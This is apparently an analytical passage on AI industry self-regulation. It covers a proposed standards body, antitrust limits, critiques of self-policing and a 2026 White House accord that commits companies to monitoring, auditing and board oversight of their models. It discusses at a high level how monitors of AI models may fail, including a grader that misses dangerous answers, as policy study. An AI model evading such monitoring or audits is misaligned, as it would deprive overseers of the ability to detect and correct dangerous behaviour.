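Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules but objects to a few large companies deciding what those rules are and who may help write them. Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he could still be right about their interest in it.

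A standard could put a competitor at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. Hassabis wants developers to help fix serious weaknesses discovered after a model's release. Google can change a model on its own servers, but a developer that releases its model for download can't change the copies people already have. If the standard required every developer to be able to repair or withdraw a released model, open models would fail regardless of their test scores. Their developers would probably raise this problem in a public consultation, but they may not be represented when the founders write the rule.

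According to 李, the working group doesn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. It could include them later if their models became capable enough, and they might then have to follow rules that their competitors had already written. The benchmark that decides who counts as a frontier developer also needs validation, because a faulty answer key could exempt a dangerous model or subject a harmless one to evaluation.

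US competition law may limit what the companies can agree on. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that AI companies could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that it could look like "moat digging", with the leading companies protecting their own position.

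Under an existing law, a standards organisation that loses a competition case over its work generally pays only the actual damages instead of three times as much. To qualify, it must already have notified the authorities of that work and must follow much the same principles as Circular A-119 sets for consensus bodies. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so it wouldn't give Amodei everything he wants, but it does give the new body a financial reason to adopt fair procedures.

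Other critics doubt that an industry can police itself at all. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. FINRA's record partly supports them, even though the government supervises it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

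Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical argument for starting with voluntary rules but called for a clear plan to make them compulsory and independent audits to check whether companies met the standards. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could, from the start, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic is now helping to plan a body that would apparently lack that power.

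Zuckerberg objects for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, without coordination across the industry. If Meta stayed out, a voluntary body would have no authority over one of the largest developers.

Stricter enforcement would address Bennett's complaint and perhaps Bengio's. It would not fix a faulty test, and could make one more harmful, because companies would have to act on its wrong results. Gomez's question about who writes the rules is therefore at least as important as who enforces them.

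### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is only a page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

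Each company promised four layers of oversight. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it independently. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This part of the accord is closest to the planned authority's work, but the published wording doesn't give the public a role in writing those standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't specify a single testing method or create a common auditor, so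 two companies could pass audits based on very different tests.

On 3 December, officials met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. Reuters reported the dates they set, based on a White House statement:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team and hires an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
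| 31 January 2027 | Companies have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

All four milestones are about controlling and auditing companies, and none requires anyone to vet the standards the auditors use. The "minimum internal standards" are for a company's own controls, and the statement doesn't mention publishing them, inviting comments or asking outsiders to check them.

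The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore begin work without knowing which standards the company has to meet. The board committee's first review is due by the same day as the standards. This schedule might work if the auditor helped improve the standards in January, but it would then later be checking a company against rules it had helped write.

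An auditor could still do some validation under the accord, because its job includes checking whether a company's detection systems work as intended. For example, it could feed the company's monitoring system 100 answers that chemists had already judged dangerous and count how many the system caught. If the system caught only 50, the auditor would have measured a fault much like the one in the invented grader. But the accord lets the auditor and the company choose the method, and the milestones don't require either of them to publish the result.
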